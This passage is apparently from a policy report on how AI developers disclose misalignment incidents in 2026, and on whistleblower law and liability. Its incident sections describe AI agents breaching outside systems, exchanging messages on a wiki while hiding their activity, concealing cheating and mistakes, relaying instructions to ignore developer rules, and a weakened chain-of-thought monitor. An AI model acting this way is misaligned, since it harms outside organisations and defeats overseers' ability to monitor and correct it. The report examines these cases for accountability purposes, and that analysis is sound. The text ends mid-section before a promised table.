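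California sued OpenAI in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. No court has tested that allegation, and it conflicts with the dates OpenAI has published. On either account, OpenAI did not recognise the attack until several days after it had ended.

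A second episode began earlier, in mid-May, when OpenAI's agents started editing DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. They made more than 15,000 edits and used the site to exchange messages. The wiki's moderator began deleting pages in June, and the agents created backups. Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety non-profit, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the activity in late August while searching for signs of unauthorised behaviour by AI agents, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, stressed that the two had only searched the open web.

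Reuters reported the incident at the start of September and said that OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks and kept quiet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September. The company denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation and rejected one outside expert's description of the activity as a hacking attempt.

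In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI explained why it had not disclosed the wiki episode. It said it had treated misalignment as a research question to cover in publications such as system cards, and that it considered the episode similar to behaviour it had already described there. In the Hugging Face case, where misalignment had caused a security breach, OpenAI said it had followed its usual procedure for security incidents.

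That explanation is partly convincing, because OpenAI had published early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways. But a general description of the behaviour doesn't help the people running a particular website. The moderator needed to know whose agents were editing the wiki and how to stop them, and he couldn't have learned either from a system card.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported that month in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions during security evaluations.

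By 11 August a Meta incident was also public. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reported that the incidents at all three companies involved the same outside testing firm. If so, they are not independent evidence of how often such incidents happen, and one company's discovery may have prompted the others to check their own tests. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* also includes an incident from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot reported their incidents months after they happened.

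The press reported more cases in the autumn. Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November, and Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites press coverage of several of these cases. On 23 September the BBC reported that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website, which the groups describe as a healthcare database. The *New York Times* reported the same day that OpenAI's systems had tried to breach four other targets. In October ABC News reported that, according to officials, an Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and Reuters reported that Anthropic's Claude had accessed paywalled Georgia vote-count data.

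The table sets out the main cases that became public in 2026. A dash marks a date missing from the reports.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told those affected | When the public knew | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: model uploads a file so that it can cite it | October 2025 | – | – | 16 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: agents share work files on the public internet | April | – | – | 16 September | OpenAI |
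| Anthropic: three organisations breached in tests | From April | – | – | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: German wiki | From mid-May | Weeks before September | – | Early September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, with warning signs in late May | 20 or 21 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Meta: incident linked to the same testing firm | Months earlier | – | – | By 11 August | – |
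| OpenAI: RubyGems, a store of software packages | – | – | – | By mid-September | Third parties |
| OpenAI: Australian government website | – | – | – | By 23 September | – |
| OpenAI: agent in training contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September | Within minutes | – | By 25 September | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | – | – | – | By 12 October | – |
| Anthropic: Georgia vote counts | – | – | – | By 25 October | – |

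The shortest delay between an event and the developer's disclosure was five days or less, for the September training run, and the longest was about 11 months, for the uploaded file. OpenAI acknowledged the wiki episode about 16 weeks after it began. These delays are shorter than the nearly two years GM waited after its staff realized the ignition switch affected the airbags. But they include only incidents that somebody noticed, and AI software changes much faster than a car.

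### Not knowing and not telling

The delay between an incident and its disclosure includes the time the developer took to notice the incident and the time it then took to disclose it. In the Hugging Face case, nearly all the delay came before OpenAI understood what had happened, and it went public a day after making the connection. In the wiki case, OpenAI knew for weeks and decided not to tell the public.

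The two cases call for different remedies. A deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident would have done little in the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI acted soon enough to meet any plausible deadline. Better monitoring, or a rule that also applied to what the company should have noticed in late May, might have prevented the attack. In the wiki case, OpenAI needed a duty to tell somebody, or a stronger reason to do so.

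OpenAI's quick announcement in July is weak evidence of how it behaves when it could stay silent. Hugging Face had already told the public about the intrusion and was investigating it, so OpenAI risked exposure if it kept quiet. No one outside OpenAI was known to be investigating the wiki when OpenAI learned of it. The wiki incident also did less harm, which may fully explain why OpenAI handled it differently.

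The dates don't show whether Anthropic delayed disclosing its three breaches. It may have taken until July to notice them and then disclosed them quickly, or it may have known about them since April and withheld the information for three months.

Existing rules may not have required a public account of the wiki episode. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* observed that the European code's deadlines apply to security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages is not clearly either. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws would not cover such events.

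California's law might apply to the wiki episode if the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. According to the researchers, the agents discussed how to avoid OpenAI's restrictions and hide their activity. It is unclear how well they hid it from OpenAI, as opposed to the wiki's moderator. Even if OpenAI did file a report with the state, the public would not see it.

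Sometimes neither the developer nor the state law is well placed to catch a problem. On 20 October, during an experiment by Trajectory Labs, about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Epoch noticed the traffic itself. According to *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a post on the Russian technology blog AndreyEx that summarises an English-language report of 16 November, Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this independently. Google was not running the experiment, so it may have learned of the behaviour no earlier than anyone else.

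Competitors can also disclose a risk before the developer does. In October the Canadian developer Cohere said that a model made by its Chinese rival Alibaba had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a contained test, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Rivals have a motive to publicise such findings, and perhaps to exaggerate them, but they can test only the models they can obtain.

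### What developers volunteered

Developers have also published findings that made them look bad. On 26 August, OpenAI released its account of the Hugging Face attack with a full technical report. It conceded that some of the misbehaviour had become more common during the model's training, and that training had then reinforced it. OpenAI could have explained the breach without revealing this. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published a separate investigation the same day.

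On 16 September OpenAI went further and published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour, some of them embarrassing. In one, an unreleased model passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal cheating, with the reassurance "You do not answer to corporations or governments", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. In others, models hid mistakes from users or put files on the internet without permission.

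Under the framework, any employee can flag a suspected case to the safety and alignment teams. Investigators work out what happened, whether it affected anyone outside and whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* sets out the three tracks:

| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
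| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | Complex, possibly affecting third parties | None |

OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slowest track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The framework therefore sets no deadline for the kind of case outsiders most need to hear about quickly. Complex cases take longer to investigate, and a hurried account can be wrong or reveal an unfixed weakness. But OpenAI disclosed its role in the July attack within a day and the technical details five weeks later, so it could have set a short deadline for a first notice and a longer one for the full report.

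OpenAI also decides which incidents are significant enough to report. It promised to lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain", according to *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, and it plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. Until then, an outsider can't easily tell whether a missing report means that nothing happened, that nobody flagged an incident or that OpenAI judged one unimportant. OpenAI cautioned that the six cases do not show how often models misbehave.

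Perhaps the most useful finding OpenAI volunteered concerns GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning steps it writes out before acting. OpenAI's evaluations found that Astra's chain of thought revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour, Fortune reported. The company had just told the public that it was spending heavily on this kind of monitoring as a safeguard after the Hugging Face attack. Disclosing that this safeguard had weakened gave critics an argument against OpenAI's newest product, and outsiders would have struggled to discover the problem themselves.

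The finding also makes other disclosures harder to interpret. If monitors catch less, even an honest developer may report fewer incidents without having a safer model, because it doesn't know about the ones the monitors missed.

Kai Chen, OpenAI's newly appointed head of alignment research, said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed", according to The Indian Express.

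The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra came out through the press. In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). OpenAI found the hazard before sale and held the product back, as Halden could have done by testing its switches before it shipped heaters.

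It is unclear whether OpenAI would have told the public why the model was late if the newspaper had not done so first. California's law would not have required OpenAI to explain, since it had not released the model. Withholding the model protected customers even if they didn't know the reason, but other developers building similar systems would still have wanted to know it.

### What has stayed private

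California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives the only figures for how much a developer has withheld. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly reported 27 of these incidents by the time of the suit, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If both numbers are right, OpenAI had not publicly reported about two-thirds of the incidents.

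The two counts may not measure the same thing. A loss of control can be an agent briefly reaching a website it should not have, and the figure does not mean that OpenAI's agents made 80 successful attacks. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and handed over redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, and notified the affected organisations. Its spokesman objected that the lawsuit singled out one company for a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

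A developer can notify the affected organisations without telling the public. According to the state's suit, as reported by Inc. Russia (2026), OpenAI wrote to dozens of organisations about intrusions by its agents, some of which exposed employees' personal data, and most of the cases never became public. Those organisations could then protect themselves, which is the main purpose of a warning, but operators of similar systems heard nothing. The notified organisations may have had their own reasons to keep quiet, since admitting a break-in can worry customers.

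The totals could be much larger. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Many may turn out to be trivial or duplicates, and a count of suspected incidents can't be compared with the 80 that OpenAI confirmed.

Most of the entries in the table involve OpenAI, but that does not show that its models misbehave more than its rivals' models. State officials and journalists have examined OpenAI more closely than its rivals since July, and it has published more case reports than it had to. Its agents were also easy to trace, because about half the usernames on the German wiki appeared to refer to OpenAI and server logs led to a cloud service that the company sometimes uses. A developer whose agents left no such clues, or one that never searched its logs, would have fewer entries.

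There is also too little evidence to show whether developers are becoming more candid. OpenAI disclosed the September training run within days, but by then it had a new framework, had received two months of bad publicity and was under investigation by California, and any of these might explain the speed. The agent's behaviour triggered an alert within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people stopped it, by California's account.

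Outside researchers may soon be able to check some of what developers say. OpenAI has announced a pilot programme that gives Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo can study only the models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property.

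## Can whistleblowers stop AI companies from hiding risks?

Outsiders found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki because the agents had left traces on the open web, but most of what a developer knows about its models leaves no such traces. Nobody outside the company can test an unreleased model without permission, and people who test a released one can't see the results that the developer left out of its system card. Employees can often see both the unreleased models and the omitted results.

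American whistleblower law protects these employees poorly because it mostly covers reports of lawbreaking. California's general statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a violation. Marlow, the hypothetical developer whose unreleased model can break into hospital networks, broke no obvious law by building it. If an engineer reported the model and Marlow fired her, she might have no claim under that statute.

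Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger, but only for government employees. Federal protections for private workers generally apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Most states protect only reports of illegal conduct. New York is an exception, covering warnings of significant harm to even one person, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis of California's AI law.

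### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In 2024 OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. People who refused risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign although he stood to lose nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements.

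In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop such agreements, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with directors, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

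OpenAI's exit agreements had much the same effect as a secret settlement, since both make it costly for someone to share the evidence they have. But a settlement offers an injured person new money, whereas OpenAI threatened to take back pay its staff had already earned.

*Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee*, a guide from Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, cites a federal rule that already bars agreements that stop people from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets. The rule helps an AI employee only if the company's conduct may have broken securities law, for instance by misleading investors about a risk.

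### The dismissal of a safety executive

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues write that she had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety within the preceding weeks. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that she had opposed an "adult mode". OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex and that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. She denies discriminating against him.

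Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The timing supports hers, but someone who raises safety concerns can also commit misconduct, and the company holds most of the records. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty discourages other employees from speaking up, since they can see that retaliation would be very hard to prove.

SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers, had taken effect that month, but it probably would not have covered her objections. Its protections for warnings about danger apply to mass harm from weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control. To be protected, she would probably have needed to show that she had reported a suspected violation of some other law.

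### What SB 53 protects

Under SB 53, any employee can report a suspected violation of the Act itself, such as a misleading safety claim or a failure to report an incident to the state. LawAI considers this the law's major success. A developer that publishes a safety framework must now follow it, so its staff can report a failure to do so as a violation of the law.

Only "covered employees" can rely on SB 53 to report a danger that breaks no law. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI expects most people whose work relates to AI safety to qualify. It thinks this may include information-security staff, because the employee provisions count some thefts of model weights as incidents. But a court could read "covered employees" to mean only the few people who work on catastrophic risk.

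The danger must be specific and substantial, and it must result from a catastrophic risk. An employee therefore has to judge whether the harm could pass the Act's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. She needs only reasonable cause to believe that it could, not proof. Still, LawAI worries that the threshold will deter people from reporting, because the likely harm from a new AI capability is hard to estimate.

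Section 1107.1, as published on FindLaw, protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate, but not reports to journalists or to the people in danger. Marlow's security engineer could tell the attorney general about the hospital-hacking model, but if she warned the hospitals, the section would not protect that warning.

A covered employee who sues a developer for punishing her must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her for legitimate reasons even if she had not made the report. This helps employees most in disputes like the one at OpenAI, where each side gives a different reason for a dismissal.

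Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. The company must send a monthly update on its investigation to whoever made the report. At least once a quarter, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report.

The channel might help with failures like the one before the Hugging Face attack, when one OpenAI team's observations did not reach the leaders who needed them. But the attack came only about six weeks after the team's discovery, so a quarterly report could have come too late.

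LawAI notes that a company may be able to work out who sent an anonymous report, especially if few people knew about the problem, and that SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid it from trying. An employee can use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger. But if the company identifies and punishes her, she can sue under section 1107.1 only if she also had reasonable cause for her belief.

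A court can award legal fees to an employee who wins, and it can order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues. That order stays in force during an appeal. When deciding whether to issue it, the court must consider how the retaliation might frighten the employee's colleagues into silence. State fines are much weaker, with a maximum that LawAI puts at $10,000 per violation, an amount Marlow earns in about 16 seconds.

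### Did late amendments gut the protections?

An earlier version of SB 53 would have protected contractors too, but amendments removed them, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argued that late changes had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* called the definition of a covered employee "quite narrow" and the definition of an incident unprecedented.

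LawAI shares some of these criticisms but also sets out the case for covering only a narrow group. People who work on critical safety incidents are best placed to judge the risks, so their reports should be better informed. Other employees can still report violations of law, and a long-term, full-time contractor at one company might persuade a court that she is really an employee.

That reasonably justifies limiting the group of employees, but not excluding contractors. Developers often hire outside firms to test their models for dangerous behaviour, so those firms' staff may understand the risks better than most employees. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation, even if they take part in a government investigation.

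### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Republican Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with Democrat Chris Coons and four other senators, would protect far more people, including contractors and former workers. It would protect them for reporting a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal the most advanced technology, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

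The bill does not require a minimum number of deaths, but the worker must also reasonably believe that the company has failed to respond properly to the danger. An engineer who reported Marlow's model while Marlow was already locking it down and warning the authorities might not qualify.

Workers could report to a regulator, law enforcement, any member of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to act. If the company retaliated, they could complain to the Secretary of Labor. If there was no final decision within 180 days, they could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. Workers who won would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

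Under the bill, no contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first. That would stop a developer from using an exit agreement to prevent reports to the government. But it wouldn't have helped Kokotajlo much in 2024, because the promise he refused to sign would have stopped him from criticising OpenAI in public, which the bill does not protect.

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass his original bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

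*Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported before that attempt that AI legislation had almost no chance of passing before the November elections. A package of House bills might reach a vote in December. The draft that the package came from includes its own whistleblower protections but would also replace state rules on frontier safety with federal ones, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). AI workers in California could therefore gain federal protection while losing some state protection.

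### New York and Europe

On 17 September 2026, without waiting for Congress, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged anyone with inside knowledge of unsafe or illegal practices at AI companies to report them through her office's online portal, anonymously if they wished. The alert did not name any company or investigation (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

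The state's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027, so for now the office must rely on other laws. Mondaq lists New York's data-security statute and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking. Both might apply to agents that break into other organisations' computers, but neither clearly applies to a dangerous model that has not yet done anything. In November the office announced a unit for enforcing AI laws. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) described it as apparently the first of its kind in any state. The unit was still hiring lawyers.

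The European Union relies on its general whistleblower directive of 2019, which the AI Act extends to breaches of the Act from August 2026. The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former workers as well as employees. LawAI notes that it also protects family members, which could matter in the San Francisco area, where both spouses often work in the industry. A whistleblower may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent.

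The directive protects reports of breaches, not of danger as such, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger can be a breach. If the European rules apply to the hospital-hacking model, an employee in Europe who knows that Marlow has done nothing about it has more to report than one relying on California's general statute.

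| | SB 53, for dangers that break no law | Federal bill | EU directive with the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees responsible for critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees, contractors, former workers and others |
| What they can report | Danger from a catastrophic risk | Substantial and specific danger that the company mishandles | Actual or likely breaches |
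| Protection for going public | None | None | In limited circumstances |
| Payment for tips | None | None | None |

### Paying for tips

Protection from retaliation can get a whistleblower her job back, usually after a long dispute, but it doesn't compensate her when clients, colleagues or future employers avoid her. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* argues that workers will stay silent unless they can recover what they lose by speaking up.

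Two American programmes go further by paying whistleblowers a share of what the government collects. The SEC pays between 10 and 30 percent when a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows that a company has cheated the government can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15 to 30 percent of the recovery.

Whistleblowers brought 979 False Claims Act suits in the 2024 financial year, according to the Justice Department, and whistleblower suits produced more than $2.4 billion of the $2.9 billion recovered under the Act. The SEC paid about $255 million to 47 whistleblowers that year. But *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm Debevoise, described lower awards and less enforcement by both agencies.

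The best evidence that rewards encourage whistleblowing comes from a 2010 study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales of frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and employees can often sue for a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Of the employee whistleblowers whom the researchers could identify, 82 percent said that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

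Health care differs from other industries in more than its whistleblower rewards. For example, billing fraud leaves records that a clerk can copy. A later study by Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos avoided comparing industries by using court rulings that changed how much whistleblowers could expect from a False Claims Act suit. Larger expected rewards led to more suits, and a higher share of suits settled, which suggests that the extra money did not simply attract weak claims.

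Neither programme fits AI hazards well, because both depend on the government recovering a large sum. California's maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million, so a 30 percent reward would be at most $300,000, much less than the equity Kokotajlo put at risk. The SEC's programme would pay nothing on that penalty, since it requires sanctions of more than $1 million. In Europe, Marlow could be fined up to $600 million, and a 10 percent reward on that would be $60 million, but the EU doesn't pay for tips about breaches of the AI Act.

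### How long a company can expect silence to last

Suppose that Marlow leaves an alarming test result out of its transparency report. If n employees know about it and each has a chance q of reporting it in any year, the chance that nobody reports it for t years is

(1 − q)^(n × t)

The table shows this chance over five years, assuming for illustration that q is 1 percent without protection, 2 percent with good protection from retaliation, and 5 percent with both that protection and a large reward.

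| | No protection | Protection | Protection and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people know | 37% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 5 people know | 78% | 60% | 28% |

If 20 people know about a risk, protecting whistleblowers is enough to make lasting silence unlikely, and adding a reward makes it almost impossible. The formula assumes that each person decides independently. In practice, colleagues may each wait for someone else to speak, which prolongs the silence, or they may come forward together, as the signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter did.

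Marlow might not report the result even if it knew a whistleblower would expose it, because California's penalty may be smaller than the cost of reporting. In that case, whistleblowers would change its decision only if exposure also led to lawsuits, lost customers or a European fine. Protecting whistleblowers and raising penalties therefore work better together than either does alone.

Rewards can also encourage companies to report to the authorities quickly, as Debevoise says Justice Department incentives do. Under a policy the department introduced in 2024, a company that hears of certain crimes from its own staff can generally avoid prosecution if it reports them within 120 days, even if the employee has already told the department. A similar rule for AI hazards would reward Marlow for telling a regulator soon after an engineer reported a hazard internally.

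### Leaks, false alarms and candour

An AI whistleblower's evidence can be dangerous. A file showing that a model helps people make a pathogen may also show readers how to make it, and proof of poor security could help a thief. That is a good reason to protect reports to officials more strongly than reports to the press, as California's SB 53 and the federal bill both do. But officials must also be able to keep the evidence safe, and LawAI found that SB 53 sets no confidentiality requirements for reports to the attorney general.

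Companies can also describe a warning as a leak. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had sent some of its directors a memo criticising its security. OpenAI accused him of leaking. He said the document in question contained ideas on safety, and that he had removed anything sensitive before sharing it with three outside researchers for comment. The company denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. A rule on which officials may receive confidential information would make such disputes easier to settle. Federal trade-secrets law already gives immunity for confidential disclosures to officials, but only when they are made to report a suspected violation of law.

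Some reports will be wrong. An engineer who sees a model alter a log may mistake a harmless bug for deception, and may not know that another team has already explained it. Mondaq warned companies that employees' concerns may reach New York's attorney general "whether well-founded or not". The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year, and more than 14,000 of them came from two people, so a few persistent senders can create a lot of work.

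Mistaken reports are harder to detect in AI than in billing fraud, because an investigator can check an invoice but may be unable to check a forecast that a model could cause a disaster. Rewards would also tempt people to exaggerate such forecasts. The case for paying whistleblowers is therefore weaker for warnings about danger than for reports of concealed test results, which investigators can check by comparing the developer's internal records with what it published.

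The threat of whistleblowing might also make people inside a company less candid. Managers may stop writing down worries or tell fewer people about bad results. In the table, cutting the number of people who know from 20 to 5 raises the chance of lasting silence from 13 to 60 percent, which more than cancels the effect of protection. No published study appears to have measured whether AI developers respond this way.

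Experience with the SEC's whistleblower awards offers some reassurance that rewards don't lead most staff to bypass their employers. If an employee reports a concern internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her as having reported on the earlier date when it decides awards. The agency has also said that most of the insiders it paid had raised their concerns at work first. However, this is little evidence about whether managers stopped putting some things in writing.

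Restricting what staff know also harms the developer. Testing a frontier model takes many people, and the engineers who could fix a problem need to hear about it. A developer that tells only five people about a problem to prevent leaks makes failures like OpenAI's before the Hugging Face attack more likely.

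## Do AI developers gain or lose by publishing dangerous findings?

A developer that publishes a dangerous finding no longer has to worry about an employee leaking it, but it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. How much that evidence can hurt the developer depends on which claims the law allows against AI developers.

### The claims developers face

In *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, Batt and Dinçer (2025) counted seven new product-liability cases against OpenAI that month, from users and families who blamed ChatGPT for psychological harm. The plaintiffs also claimed negligence and wrongful death, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

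The negligence claims depend on whether OpenAI took reasonable care, given what it knew or should have known. The product claims add the duty to warn and, in some states, strict liability for a defective design, but only if a chatbot counts as a product, which American courts have not settled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead to the extent that they concerned the design of its app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software.

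State attorneys general can also sue under consumer-protection laws, which forbid misleading statements to the public. They need evidence that what a company told people conflicted with what it knew, but they usually don't have to prove that a statement injured a particular customer.

Outsiders have a harder time holding Marlow liable. If a criminal uses Marlow's model to attack a hospital, Marlow can argue that the criminal caused the harm. If Marlow's own agent attacks the hospital during a test, there is no criminal to blame. California law also bars a developer from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, as *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports. Marlow could still argue that the attack was unforeseeable, but a misalignment finding in its own files would be strong evidence against that.

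Two federal bills from 2025 would change these rules. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let victims bring federal claims for defective design and failure to warn. This would make it more expensive for developers to withhold a finding. The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would reward publication by protecting developers from some suits over errors that arise when professionals such as doctors use their models, if the developer publishes a model's known limitations and keeps that information up to date. That protection would not cover a suit over a break-in to a hospital's network. Neither bill appears to have become law by the end of November 2026.

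### What a developer gains and loses by publishing

Publishing a dangerous capability can help sell the model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic released detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model, and reported a leap in its hacking ability, before releasing the model itself. A bank that wants to find flaws in its own software might see that as a reason to buy. Publishing a misalignment finding, by contrast, is likely to reduce sales, because an agent that hides its mistakes or exceeds its instructions is a worse product for almost every customer.

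The harm from misalignment falls partly on customers, for example when an agent deletes a customer's files. A developer with a better-behaved model would gain by proving it, which could start the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom described. But outsiders can seldom reproduce developers' safety tests, so the proof is weak. The harm from a hacking capability falls mostly on people who aren't customers, and customers who don't bear it have no reason to pay less for a model with that capability.

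Under a negligence rule, a published finding can show that a developer was careful, since it tested the model and acted on the result. This evidence is most useful to the developer when the danger has an accepted response. A developer that finds a hacking capability can restrict access, block suspicious requests and warn likely targets. Nobody has an equally reliable remedy for a model that deceives its developer, so a published misalignment finding may prove only that the developer knew of a danger and continued without fixing it.

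Charnock and colleagues argue that developers earn trust by publishing their practices, since outsiders can check later claims against the record, and that rivals may then compete to look the most responsible. The low scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index suggest that this competition is weak. Readers may also take a long list of misalignment reports as a sign of bad models when it reflects a thorough search. Publishing probably helps with recruitment, especially in misalignment research, where scientists build careers on published results, but nobody appears to have measured how much.

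Findings can also influence the rules a developer will face. Evidence that models help hackers tends to support limits on who may use them, which a developer with its own access controls can meet more easily than its rivals. Evidence that agents escape tests instead supports limits on the developer. In September, two months after the Hugging Face attack, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

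Charnock and colleagues accept that disclosing information about internal models could alert competitors to a new training run, or show adversaries and misaligned models how to evade safeguards. A developer that finds a dangerous capability can usually announce the danger and withhold the method. Withholding the method has a bigger downside when the finding is about misalignment, because other developers may need it to check whether their own models behave the same way.

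### What each liability rule would lead a developer to do

Suppose Marlow discovers what its hospital-hacking model can do only after releasing it. If Marlow stays silent, there is a 2 percent chance of an attack that does $200 billion of harm. If it warns hospitals and adds safeguards, the chance falls to 0.5 percent, but the work and lost sales cost Marlow $1.5 billion. Warning is better for society because it cuts the expected harm from $4 billion to $1 billion. But Marlow could pay at most $90 billion after an attack.

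The table gives Marlow's expected cost in billions of dollars. The negligence columns use the $90 billion limit and assume that a court would accept the warning and safeguards as reasonable care.

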